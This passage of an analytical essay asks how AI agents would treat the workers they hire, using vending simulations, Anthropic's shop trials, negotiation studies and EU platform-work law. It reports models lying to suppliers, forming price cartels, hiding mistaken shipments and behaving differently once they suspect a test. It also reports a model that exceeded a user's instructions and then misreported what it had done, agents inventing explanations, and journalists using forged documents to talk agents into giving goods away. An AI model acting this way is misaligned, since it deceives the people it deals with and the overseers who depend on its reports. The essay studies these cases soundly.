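| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Yes |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Yes |

The top scorer was the honest one, so lying isn't necessary for doing well, though honesty doesn't guarantee it. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no deception by that model, which earned much less than Opus 4.7. Most of its problems were due to incompetence. It sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did and often left its machine nearly empty. But it also accepted supplier prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated, and its honesty may explain part of that difference.

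These models often detect that they are in a simulation. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 reasoned it could skip a payment because the customers weren't real. Its successor, Fable 5.2, recalled a paper about the test and flagged a supplier's closure and customers' complaints as possible traps, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). A model may behave worse than it would with real people if it concludes that nobody can get hurt, or better if it concludes that an examiner is watching. The simulation can show what behavior a profit goal produces in a model, but the rates of lying it records are a poor guide to how often an agent would lie to a real courier.

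### Does an agent hide whatever would be costly to tell?

Platforms hid facts that would have led workers to turn down jobs. An agent that hires people has the same reason to hide such facts, and it writes the job advertisement and every message that follows. Luna didn't disclose in its advertisements that it was an AI because that would have led people to turn down the jobs.

The simulations don't support the much stronger claim that a goal-pursuing system withholds information whenever disclosure would keep it from reaching its goal. Training evidently sets some limits that the goal doesn't override. GPT-6 Astra never lied to get a lower price. Opus 5.5 did lie, but it considered colluding with its rivals about thirty times and decided against it each time. Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to make it.

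But a count of lies leaves out withheld information. Uber withheld destinations from drivers without lying about them. A buyer can be honest without mentioning that it would have paid more, and nobody would call that misconduct. So we can't infer much from Astra's clean record about whether it would tell a courier, without being asked, that the parcel weighs 30 kilograms.

Fable 5's refusals were also odd, in that it would fix prices but not defraud an insurer. The lab speculates that the model's limits depended more on how easily someone could detect the misconduct than on how much harm it would do, but warns against reading too much into one test. If the lab is right, people hired for a single errand have the most to worry about. Suppose an agent saves $5 on a hire by leaving out an awkward fact, and a worker who finds out will quit and cost $40 to replace. The omission then saves money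 on average if the chance of discovery is below 5 ÷ 40, or 12.5 percent. A shop assistant will probably discover the fact within a week, while someone who stands in a square with a sign for two hours may never find out.

This reasoning applies only to agents that respond to consequences, but some do. Opus 4.8 seemed to refuse misconduct mostly from fear of punishment, whereas an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had cited ethics. If a model behaves well because someone might report it, it could behave differently toward workers who have nobody to complain to.

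Agents can also mislead the people they work for. In September 2026 OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, after its researchers raised safety concerns during internal testing (CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). The company confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). The tests had found that it could go beyond a user's instructions and then misreport what it had done (IANS, *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests*, 2026). The reported problems did not involve workers, but a deployer usually learns how an agent treats workers from the agent itself. A model with this fault could hide a drawback from the workers and then hide from the deployer that it had done so.

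### Wages set in conversation

Platforms have a reason to personalise pay because they keep whatever they don't pay out, and workers can't compare offers because they see only their own. Both conditions also hold when an agent hires strangers one at a time. The agent can also learn about the lowest pay they would accept by asking what they charge, how soon they could start and what else they have on that day.

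Suppose a job is worth $30 to the deployer, and an applicant's minimum could be anything between $10 and $30, with every figure equally likely. If the agent knows nothing else, its best offer is $20, which half the applicants will accept. If one question reveals whether an applicant's minimum is above or below $20, the agent does best to offer $20 to the cheaper half, who all accept, and $25 to the others, half of whom accept. Further questions narrow the range again:

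| What the agent learns first | Applicants hired | Deployer's average gain per applicant | Applicants' average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | $5.00 | $2.50 |
| Which half of the range | 75% | $6.25 | $3.13 |
| Which quarter | 87.5% | $7.81 | $2.03 |
| The exact minimum | 100% | $10.00 | $0 |

The first answer helps applicants on average, because some who would have turned down $20 now get a better offer. They lose from the second question on. If applicants answer truthfully, a short chat about pay can therefore benefit both sides, while a long one benefits only the deployer.

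There is no good evidence yet that agents do this to workers. Luna did roughly the opposite and paid generously. The nearest parallel is again with suppliers, where Opus 4.7 negotiated prices half as high as those Opus 4.8 accepted. An agent can also make a low offer through ignorance. *Project Vend* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that Claudius, an agent in a shop at Anthropic's offices, tried to recruit a member of staff as a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Claudius also had no authority to employ anybody.

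Today's agents may be poor at calculating the most profitable wage, but they can leave that calculation to conventional code. *Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) describes an experiment on dividing a budget between the parts of a project. An AI model estimated how much each part would gain from extra money, and an ordinary algorithm used those estimates to divide the budget. This preserved more of the project's quality than letting the model divide the money directly, and the advantage grew as the budget got tighter. An agent could set wages the same way, using its conversation with each person to estimate the lowest wage they would accept and a few lines of code to choose the offer.

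### Monitoring that can read

Neither a platform nor an agent can see its workers. The platform relies on data from their phones, which costs almost nothing to collect, while many tasks on RentAHuman call for a photo as proof.

An agent can also interpret material that used to need a human reader. In 2025, Andon Labs had AI agents running seven real vending machines in technology companies' offices (*Safety Report*, 2025). The lab couldn't keep reading everything the agents wrote, so it had other AI models read their messages and report problems in real time. To save money, the lab showed each model only a short stretch of the conversation, and it overlapped the stretches so that nothing was missed between them. A more capable model periodically read the whole history.

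An employer could already use the same system on its staff's messages, but it would have the same weakness. The lab found that a model with so little context often couldn't tell whether a statement was true. If a worker writes "I'm already there", the software might flag it as a lie because it doesn't have the earlier message about a change of address.

Long before agents use information consistently, they will probably collect more of it than a human manager would. Luna had cameras in the shop and still left most of one employee's late arrivals unrecorded. Unused data is still a risk to workers, because an agent can search months of it later when somebody asks for grounds for dismissal.

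### Targets and side effects

Delivery apps punished lateness and left riders to bear the danger of running red lights. The platforms rewarded performance on a few metrics, and the harm shifted to areas that nobody measured.

An agent under a target can do the same thing. In the second phase of Anthropic's shop, another agent, called Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive and set goals for Claudius, such as selling 100 items in a week. Anthropic added Cash partly because Claudius gave discounts too freely. Discounts then fell by about 80 percent, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and each refund or credit cost the shop the whole sale instead of part of it. Anthropic thinks the shop may have begun to make money despite Cash.

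Claudius was software, so nobody suffered from these targets. The vending simulations show more clearly who is harmed when a goal leaves someone out. A refund lowers the final balance but an unhappy customer mostly doesn't, and Grok 4.7 refused most refunds. For a worker, the equivalent harms are unpaid waiting, travel and tiredness, none of which affects the deployer's bank account unless workers quit.

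One advantage of a goal in ordinary language over a platform's formula is that it can mention things nobody has measured. A deployer can write "make a profit, but don't send anyone out in a storm" without building a storm sensor. The risk is therefore greatest when the deployer gives the agent only a numerical target.

### Four predictions

| Pattern | Cause on platforms | Is it present with an AI agent? | Prediction | What would refute it |
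|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld information | Workers who knew would refuse some jobs | Yes, mainly where nobody asks and discovery is unlikely | Agents mention a job's drawback less often when it would cost them applicants, especially for one-off jobs | Agents volunteer costly facts as often as harmless ones |
| Personalised pay | The company keeps what it doesn't pay, and workers can't compare offers | Yes, and conversation reveals more than past behaviour | Agents with a cost target offer less to applicants who reveal that they need the money | Equally skilled applicants get the same offers whatever they reveal |
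| Close monitoring | The company can't see workers, and data is cheap | Yes, and the agent can read messages and pictures | For the same job and pay, agents demand more proof than human managers do | Jobs assigned at random to agents and people require equal proof |
| Pressure on what is measured | Rewards and penalties attach to a few numbers | Yes, if the goal is only a number | Agents told only to make a profit leave workers with more unpaid time than agents also told to look after them | Unpaid time is the same under both instructions |

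Researchers could test most of these predictions cheaply by posing as applicants. To test the prediction about pay, they would send an agent two sets of applications that are identical except that one set mentions overdue rent. If offers typically varied by about $5 and the true gap between the groups was $2, about 100 applications in each group would usually be enough to detect it. The tests should use agents that are hiring for real jobs, because models can act differently when a task looks like a test.

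### Rules that no deployer thought of

Someone proposed each of a platform's rules and could explain it, but an AI agent can write its own. In the vending simulation, Grok 4.7 sometimes received a duplicate shipment by mistake, and it wrote a policy of hiding these duplicates into its notes. Fable 5 planned to turn a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. The instructions mentioned neither tactic.

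Most rules an agent invents will be harmless or useful, like the lateness policy in Luna's staff handbook. But a deployer can't forbid a rule it hasn't thought of, and workers can't object to a policy that exists only in the agent's notes. Deliveroo's riders in Bologna, by contrast, could show the court the booking terms.

Agents can also persuade. Uber sent thousands of drivers much the same message that demand would be high, but an agent can write to one person and use what that person has told it. To get a rival to restore its prices, Opus 4.8 warned that the rival "would bleed out first" in a price war, then said it didn't want that for anyone. Luna's employee who was saving for a car had already supplied the best argument for taking another shift, and Luna could use it without making anything up. We don't yet know how well such appeals would work on staff over several months.

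### Why a worker may not see what a job is for

An agent can split a goal into tasks and give a worker only one of them. This can hide the purpose of the work even if nobody intends it.

Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen explain why with a model by Demirer and colleagues, in which work is a sequence of steps. An employer can give each step to a person, an AI, or a person with AI help. When an AI does several steps in a row, a person has to check only the last one. Suppose a job has five steps, AI can do the middle three, and each check costs $2. Checking the three steps separately would cost $6, but checking only the last costs $2. The cheapest arrangement therefore has people do the first and last steps and AI do the three in between.

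One person might photograph the front of a building. Software then identifies the tenant, searches court records and writes a letter, and a second person delivers it. The letter could be a prize notification or an attempt to frighten the tenant out of their home. Neither worker can tell which it is from their own part, and the deployer, who asked only for a result, may not know how the job was divided.

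Factory workers and Mechanical Turk workers have long done fragments of larger jobs. But assembly-line workers can see the car at the end of the building, and Uber drivers know the purpose of a trip because the passenger is in the back seat. Jobs could also shrink suddenly. In the model, better AI makes little difference to how an employer divides the work until it is reliable enough to make a longer chain of automated steps worthwhile. A job that included four of the five steps could then shrink to one.

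The effect depends on where the AI-friendly steps fall in the job. If they are scattered, long chains of them are hard to form and people keep more of the work. Researchers could measure what workers lose by asking them afterwards what their errand was for and comparing their answers with the agent's plan.

### Is it the firm or the software?

There is a good argument that the people who deploy management software, rather than the software itself, are responsible for these harms. Uber set the commission and recruited so many drivers that they all waited longer for work. Amazon's managers, not its tracking software, refused to keep the pause on write-ups for slow work. Mechanical Turk and CloudFactory both used software to run similar piecework but treated workers quite differently. Hu and colleagues cite research that traces many of algorithmic management's harms to systems that put managerial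 efficiency ahead of workers' wellbeing, a priority that people choose. Employers also cheated and rushed workers long before they had apps, particularly where workers had nowhere else to go. On this view, an AI agent will be about as good a boss as its deployer wants, as Andon Labs' well-paid shop assistants show.

The argument is strong for platforms, where people choose both the aim and the rules, but weaker for agents, because the deployer chooses the aim and much of the method comes from the model. The vending simulation separates aim from method quite well, since every model has the same owner, starting money, market and instructions. GPT-6 Astra dealt honestly with suppliers, while GPT-6 Sol, from the same developer, lied to them and kept goods it hadn't paid for. Only the model differed, so the firm's aims can't explain the difference in conduct.

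Andon Labs found that its real-world vending agents became less generous after someone reminded them to make a profit. A better experiment would run two models under two instructions, one to maximise profit and one to break even and treat everybody decently. If the goal determines the behaviour, both models should behave well under the second instruction. If some deception persists, an employer can't rely on a decent goal alone to make an agent behave decently.

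Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen offer a more hopeful reason to focus on the deployer. Economists have to take a human manager's interests as given, but people can program or train an agent's objective, so a deployer could include workers' welfare in it. They also note that agents lack built-in common sense and values for situations the goal doesn't cover, and managing people consists largely of such situations.

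The argument also depends on market power. A café with two baristas can't dictate wages as a dominant platform can, so an agent running the café should do less harm, as long as each employer's agent acts alone. In a separate set of business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally collusive, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten, so Fable 5 may not be the more collusive model. Those cartels raised prices for customers, but agents that hire from the same pool of workers could just as easily agree on what to pay.

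The effect on wages could be large, because an employer's most profitable wage is lower when fewer workers leave after a pay cut. If one café cuts pay, its staff can leave for a neighbouring café, but that won't help them if the cafés' agents all cut pay together. The software would then give small employers a platform's power over wages, possibly without their knowing it. Such collusion isn't inevitable, since Opus 5.5 took part in no cartels, months after Opus 5 had proposed or joined one in every Arena game it played.

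### Kind, talkative and forgetful

Developers train language models to be considerate, and this can make them too generous. In 2025 one of the real vending agents sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000 and agreed to supply a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. Anthropic suspects that training for helpfulness led its shop's agents to decide like "a friend who just wants to be nice." Luna and Mona approved every request for time off. Ride-hailing apps never erred in this direction, and any prediction that AI bosses will be harsh should take this generosity seriously.

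This kindness goes mainly to whoever is in the conversation. The customers who got absurd discounts had asked for them. Workers also benefit when they can talk to their boss, and they are better off than a driver who can only let a countdown run out. But if a customer asks for delivery by six o'clock and the agent agrees, a courier who isn't in the chat may bear the burden.

This leniency is also easy to remove. Anthropic got rid of many unwise discounts with better prompts. A deployer who wants a tougher manager may only need to add a paragraph to the prompt, unless the developer has trained the model to resist such instructions.

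Unlike a surge map, an agent can explain its decisions, but it sometimes makes the explanation up. Petersson of Andon Labs asked a vending agent based on the small model gpt-oss-20b who made sure its prices were fair. It described a four-person pricing team that didn't exist, named all four members when he asked, and added that at least two of them reviewed every price change. Andon Labs says that nearly all the deception it found in its real machines consisted of agents making things up like this to please customers. Most other false statements looked like honest mistakes, although the lab admits that deception and mistakes are hard to tell apart.

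Explanations from newer models aren't necessarily reliable, even though these models are much more capable than gpt-oss-20b and some are more honest. A worker who asks why their shifts have been cut needs some way to check the answer, such as a record of the rota, but a fluent reply may make them less likely to check.

An agent's forgetfulness is the weakest protection for workers because it can be fixed. Claudius's results improved a good deal once it could always see what it had paid for an item and had to look up prices and delivery times before quoting them. Showing an agent the lateness policy whenever somebody clocks in would be no harder. Agents still need to improve a lot at running businesses in general. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three leading models each ran five real online businesses, which together made 12 sales and lost about $2,700. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses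 for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best performer, GPT-6.2 Astra, sold nothing and lost an average of $89 per business. But the trial lasted just over three days, and few human founders would have made a profit by then.

More capable models aren't necessarily less considerate. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model facing a very hard task will exceed its permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol, without OpenAI's usual safeguards, did so 48 percent of the time, and the more capable GPT-6 Astra never did. But the next Astra model was the one that OpenAI shelved, so conduct doesn't improve steadily from one version to the next.

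Competition between deployers gives less reason for optimism. A shop that can't pay less rent than its rival may try to pay lower wages, and its owner can switch to a tougher model in an afternoon. Competition does no harm if honest agents earn as much as dishonest ones. In the vending simulation, GPT-6 Astra earned $1,087 more than GPT-6 Sol, which lied, but a simulated year cost $810 in fees with Astra and $104 with Sol. After fees, Astra was only $381 ahead, well within the margin of about $1,000 that Andon Labs gives for its average. Many small businesses would choose Sol for its lower fees.

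## Can workers still resist or game a boss that reasons?

Workers can argue with an AI agent, which reads what they write and may change its decision, whereas a driver can't argue with a surge map. The best evidence of how easily agents can be persuaded comes from vending machines run by AI agents, where customers have spent months trying to get things for free. Granting a discount is like granting a raise, in that it pleases the person asking and costs the business money. But unlike customers, who lose nothing if they fail, workers may lose their jobs.

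### From free snacks to a rejected letter

In early 2025 Anthropic put Claudius in charge of a small office shop for about a month. Staff used the company's chat system to talk it into handing out many discount codes and giving away items ranging from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. One employee questioned offering a 25 percent staff discount when 99 percent of the customers were staff. Claudius announced that it would get rid of discount codes, but started offering them again within days.

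For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models and added Seymour Cash, the AI chief executive. Cash refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests to go easy on customers but approved nearly nine in ten. Discounts still fell sharply, perhaps partly because staff had grown tired of asking for them. Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots. A worker who appealed from one agent to another might find that both shared them too.

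Anthropic then let the Wall Street Journal's newsroom try both versions. In Joanna Stern's account, which To Vima carries, the first version was strict while only a handful of people could write to it, but gave way after nearly 70 journalists joined the channel. One reporter pressed it over more than 140 messages, and another cited a company rule that didn't exist. All the prices dropped to zero, and the agent ended up more than $1,000 in the red. The second version, with Cash in charge, held out for a while, until Cash accepted forged board documents from a reporter and everything was free again.

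By June 2026, a forgery no longer worked, at least in one test. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes about 25 Fortune journalists trying to break Vendo, an agent buying supplies for a conference. Vendo refused to buy firearms and marijuana, and rejected a fake letter that presented a request as officially approved.

This is probably real progress, but the two newsrooms didn't run the same test. The Fortune letter seems to have supported a request for prohibited goods, which Claudius had mostly refused even in its first month (though the Journal's agent offered to buy stun guns). The Journal's forgeries were about prices. Workers are more likely to ask for money or a day off than for prohibited goods, and Fortune doesn't report whether a forged letter could have secured a discount.

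Vendo still struggled to keep track of things when it handled dozens of requests at once. It lost several orders and recorded items as bought when they weren't, then ordered everything the night before the conference. If an agent wrongly recorded an employee's wages as paid, the employee would need proof, not just a good argument, and someone other than the agent to show it to.

### What is a concession worth?

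Some of the most extreme concessions by AI agents never cost the business anything. One of the real vending agents run by Andon Labs sold a Cybertruck for $1, but later asked the lab for guidance and cancelled the orders from that promotion. Someone posing as lab staff persuaded an agent to sell MacBooks for $5 each, but no order went through because a person had to approve purchases. A worker who talks an agent into a raise could likewise lose it as soon as the deployer checks the payroll.

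Newer agents can also be much less obliging. TechRepublic reports that Claude Opus 5 paid customers only $8.54 in refunds across six of the competitive vending simulations. It also broke 11 truces with rival agents, compared with two for a GPT model and one for Kimi, a Chinese model. If a model like this promised its staff better shifts in return for working a busy weekend, they would be safer getting those shifts before they worked the weekend.

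### Honest arguments

Workers can change an agent's decision without tricking it, by telling it a fact it missed. Claudius dropped its plan to hire a security guard when an employee told it that it had no authority to do so. Cash cancelled a contract to sell onions at a price fixed in advance when someone told it that a 1958 American law bans such deals. The freelancers in Rahman's study had no way to challenge their secret scores like this.

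However, the Journal's reporters showed that an agent that accepts true statements about the law may also accept false ones. Deployers will want to fix this, and the fix could hurt honest workers. If an agent receives 200 sick notes, ten of them forged, a stricter check might catch eight of the forgeries but also reject one in ten of the genuine notes, turning away 19 people who are really ill. Fortune's journalists showed that Vendo could reject a fake letter. They don't seem to have tried a genuine one, so we can't tell whether Vendo had become better at judging letters or just more suspicious of them.

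### Divided by separate deals

Conversation gives each worker a better chance of getting an exception, but it could make collective action harder. Surge log-offs and #DeclineNow depended on a fixed rule that applied to everyone. An agent can treat each worker differently and change its policy overnight, sometimes unintentionally, as Claudius did with its discount codes.

An agent can also make private offers. If ten couriers demand another $2 an hour each, paying them all costs $20 an hour. The agent could instead offer $3 to the two who are organising the others, which costs $6. Both organisers do better than they would if the campaign succeeded, and the other eight get nothing. Employers have long tried this, and Gojek courted some of its drivers' leaders with side jobs. But a human manager has limited time for private negotiations, while an agent can negotiate with every worker each week.

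This works only if the offers stay secret. If the other eight couriers find out and demand $3 too, the agent would have to pay $30 an hour in total, more than the original demand. Comparing pay is even more useful under an AI boss than under an app, although workers can infer less from it about what they will be offered next. There is no good evidence so far that agents divide workers this way.

Agents may also detect coordination. If ten couriers each turn down one order in five, independently of each other, the chance that all ten refuse the same order is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. A few lines of code could flag that as a boycott, and an agent that reads messages could also notice ten complaints with similar wording. But couriers' decisions aren't independent when an order is obviously terrible. They will all refuse $2 for a ten-mile trip without having spoken to each other, so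 an agent could easily mistake a bad offer for a conspiracy. Detecting a strike also does little to stop it, because strikers want the boss to notice.

Workers may still be able to share one kind of rule, about how a particular model behaves. Most agents run on models from a few developers, so workers at different companies may have much the same boss. Claudius, for example, was too eager to please at both Anthropic and the Journal. Workers who pooled their knowledge of a model could use that knowledge with every employer that ran it, until the developer updated the model or the employer switched to another.

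The Journal's journalists did something like this when, in Stern's words, they "collectively tried to outsmart" Claudius. They could all see the same channel, and the agent became easier to persuade as more people joined in. The size of the group may not have been the cause, since Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the agent lost track of its instructions as the conversation grew. The journalists had advantages that few workers have. People who run errands for an agent generally can't see its other conversations, and a worker who forged a board resolution would risk much more than the journalists did.

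### Sending an agent to bargain

Workers could also have an AI agent negotiate for them. The best test of this so far is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), in which 69 of the company's employees let agents buy and sell their belongings. Claude interviewed each employee about what they wanted to trade and at what price, and the agents then haggled without human involvement. In the market whose deals were honored, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people later brought in the goods.

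Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two of the runs, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, instead of the stronger Opus 4.5. Nobody knew which model they had. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These are gains of 12 to 13 percent on an average price of about $20. The same broken bike sold for $38 with Haiku and $65 with Opus.

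The two effects nearly cancel out. By these estimates, two Opus agents would settle within 25 cents of the price two Haiku agents would reach. A worker might therefore need a strong agent just to avoid getting a worse deal from an employer that has one.

People mostly failed to notice that they had done worse. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated the fairness of deals at 4.05 on average for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. They may have preferred the better results, though. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus run higher. That could be chance, but a sample this small would reach statistical significance only about one time in six even if 61 percent of people (17 in 28) really do prefer the results they get with Opus. These people had also seen the results of all four markets, whereas a worker with a single job offer would have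 nothing to compare it with.

Telling an agent to bargain aggressively didn't help. Items from aggressive sellers sold for about $6 more, but those sellers had set asking prices about $26 higher, which explained almost all of the gap. The person behind the agent can still matter. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of agents in supply chains, cites an experiment by Imas and colleagues in which results still varied substantially from one person to another.

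What a worker tells the agent about money could matter more than tone. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models haggle over real products such as cars and electronics. Buying agents with large budgets gave in sooner, even though they were told to get the lowest possible price. A worker's agent, which is selling labor, could make a similar mistake. If it knows that the worker would accept $15 an hour, it may settle near $15 when the employer would have paid $20. Some agents in the study also broke their limits, with buyers going over budget and sellers accepting less than the product had cost.

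In those simulations, the seller's model mattered much more than the buyer's. Changing the seller's model moved the average discount by up to 14.9 percentage points when the buyer was weak, while changing the buyer's model moved it by only 2.6 when the seller was weak. This may be less encouraging for workers, who are selling their labour, than it looks, because the simulated seller knew what the product had cost and the buyer didn't. In hiring, the employer usually knows more about what the job is worth. The two effects were also about equal in Project Deal.

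Workers may also have to give up control to get the full benefit of an AI agent. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), 243 people played bargaining games in groups of three with an AI as their adviser, coach or delegate. The AI's proposals created more value than people's own, but people with an adviser or coach often changed or ignored them. Letting the AI decide avoided this, and the results suggest that people benefited. But one of the agents in Project Deal bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had, and a worker whose agent accepted an unwanted night shift could not set the mistake aside as easily.

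Workers who bargain through an AI agent may earn less simply because it is an AI. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026), players labeled as AI earned about 18 percent less than those labeled as human, even when the label described them as delegates for people. The experiment tested only the label, and actual agents might bargain well enough to make up the loss. The result is more relevant to bargaining with a human employer or colleagues than with an AI boss, which may not treat other AIs differently.

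A worker also can't easily check what they are getting. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen point out that a user often can't see which model is handling a request, and that the provider may prefer a cheaper one. Project Deal suggests that the user may not be able to tell from the results either. A union or drivers' group would be in a better position, because it could test several agents on the same negotiation and choose one for all its members. That agent could also record every offer the members received, which would make deals with the organisers much harder to hide.

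### Refusing, quitting, organising and going to law

Workers can still use the older forms of pressure, none of which requires understanding how the agent reasons. Refusing a task hurts the deployer only if nobody else will do it. RentAHuman had about 100 applicants for every filled place in its first weeks, so one refusal made no difference. At Luna's shop, one late employee kept the doors closed for 68 minutes. The worker also needs enough money to go without the job, so refusing is hardest for people who depend most on the work.

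Quitting puts pressure on a boss when workers are expensive to replace, and agents may make replacing them cheaper. Luna's phone interviews took at most five hours in total and no manager's time. If replacing someone who works 20 hours a week costs $600, the same money would cover a $1-an-hour raise for 30 weeks. If automated hiring cuts the cost to $200, it would cover only ten weeks. But quick interviews don't make new hires reliable, and an employer that loses a good barista may replace them with one who is rarely on time.

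Workers need to find each other before they can organise. The staff of a shop or café meet every day, and Jakarta's drivers met at roadside shelters. People who do single errands for the same agent may never meet, and if the agent posts jobs under several names, they may not know they share a boss. They would need an outside meeting place, such as a forum or a union, before they could compare offers or agree to stop work.

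To take legal action, workers need evidence and a deployer they can identify and sue. An agent that manages people in writing produces a lot of evidence, including promises and reasons that a human boss might only have given aloud, but workers should keep their own copies because the deployer controls the originals. Luna's staff could identify the deployer from their contracts with Andon Labs, but someone who did an errand for an account called "Claude" might have only a username.

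## Can people effectively oversee a boss that is software?

Since 2018 the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has restricted decisions that software makes alone and that seriously affect a person. Closing a driver's account is clearly one of these. The regulation allows some exceptions, such as when a contract makes automated decisions necessary, but even then the person can give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to step in.

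The restriction covers only decisions based *solely* on automated processing, so a company can try to avoid it by paying somebody to click "approve" on whatever the software proposes. Drivers have tested in court whether such approval is enough.

### When is human review only symbolic?

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on three linked cases that drivers had brought against Uber and its rival Ola. Uber had closed some drivers' accounts for alleged fraud without any personal contact, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*. Uber told the drivers that the decision was final, according to *Uber judgment* by the law firm BDK Advokati. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the software's findings, and a lower court had agreed. The appeal court found that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act", in the translation quoted by the London barristers' chambers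 Fountain Court, so the decisions counted as solely automated.

The court also rejected trade secrecy as a reason for Uber to withhold an explanation, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*. Drivers also won their appeal in the Ola case, where they had asked about a "fraud probability score", an "earning profile" and how the company allocated journeys, WageIndicator reports.

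It makes sense to judge a review by what the reviewer did. A reviewer who sees only a fraud score can either accept it or guess. To disagree for a good reason, they need information the software didn't use, such as the driver's explanation for a strange route.

In a December 2023 case about the German credit-rating company SCHUFA, the EU's highest court ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on the score. Biber, a legal scholar who discusses the case alongside the Amsterdam rulings, argues that people need to take a meaningful part in such decisions. By the court's reasoning, an AI agent's recommendation to dismiss a worker could count as the decision if the manager nearly always follows it.

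Winning in court didn't immediately get two Uber drivers, from Britain and Portugal, an explanation of their automated dismissal. In October 2023 a judge ordered Uber to pay €584,000 for still not providing one, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a statement by ADCU, the drivers' union that helped bring the case. The first sum equals 146 days at the daily rate.

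A much larger penalty followed in August 2026, when the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for closing accounts automatically between 2018 and 2022. Software had suspended drivers for suspected fraud, and had suspended or permanently removed them for low ratings. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French regulator that worked on the case, describes a "complete absence of human intervention", whereas the Amsterdam court had found a review that was too weak.

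Uber has appealed, and there is no final ruling (European Data Protection Board, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*). The company told Reuters that its policies include human reviews (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). Both sides could be right, because the fine concerns the years up to 2022 and the Dutch authority says Uber has since stopped the violations.

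Outside oversight therefore seems to have changed how Uber removes drivers, but slowly. More than 170 French drivers complained in 2020, and the fine, which came six years later, doesn't restore the income they lost. Uber's three earlier Dutch fines are also unresolved, according to *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026).

### What the Platform Work Directive requires

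Under the GDPR, a worker can ask for a human after the software has decided. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, requires a human being to make the decision in the first place whenever a platform restricts, suspends or closes an account, or does something equally damaging. It also sets out what platforms must tell workers, and when:

| When | What the platform owes |
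|---|---|
| Before recruitment begins | Information about any automated systems it uses to choose among applicants |
| By the first working day | A concise account of the systems that affect the worker, including the main factors, how much each one counts and the grounds for closing an account |
| Before a change that affects working conditions | New information about the systems |
| After any significant decision that software made or supported | An explanation, and a contact person who can discuss it |
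| By the day it closes an account or refuses to pay | Written reasons |
| Within two weeks of a request for review | A written reply that deals with the substance |
| At least every two years | An evaluation of how the systems affect workers, carried out with their representatives |

The people who oversee the software must have the training and authority to overrule it, and the platform may not punish them for doing so. Platforms that break these rules can be fined up to the GDPR maximum of €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Most of the rules on software also protect self-employed workers. Under a separate part of the directive, if the facts show that a platform directs and controls the work, the worker is presumed to be an employee unless the platform proves otherwise.

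The directive's wording leaves some gaps. The people who oversee the system as a whole must have competence and authority, but the only requirement for dismissal is that "a human being" decide. A platform might give that job to a clerk with 300 cases a day. Whether courts would allow this probably depends on whether they apply the reasoning of the Amsterdam rulings. Software can still set the pay for each job, as long as the platform discloses the main factors. Two of the deadlines also conflict. A platform must correct a wrongful decision within two weeks of making it, but a worker who asks for a review ten days after losing an account might not get a reply until day 24.

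Platforms can reasonably object that some suspensions can't wait for a person, and the directive has no exception for emergencies. If a passenger reports an assault at three in the morning, software can block the driver within a second. But a company that sells rides at that hour can also keep somebody on duty, and software can put the report at the top of their screen.

Reviewing permanent removals properly is affordable too. If a platform with 100,000 drivers considers removing 2 percent of them each month, spending half an hour on each of those 2,000 cases would take 1,000 hours a month, or about seven full-time staff.

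### Four countries out of 27

EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so, according to a survey by the news site EUobserver reported in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026). Malta and Cyprus already had laws that give platform workers employment status, while Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had adopted parts of the directive. Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, hadn't published a draft, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026).

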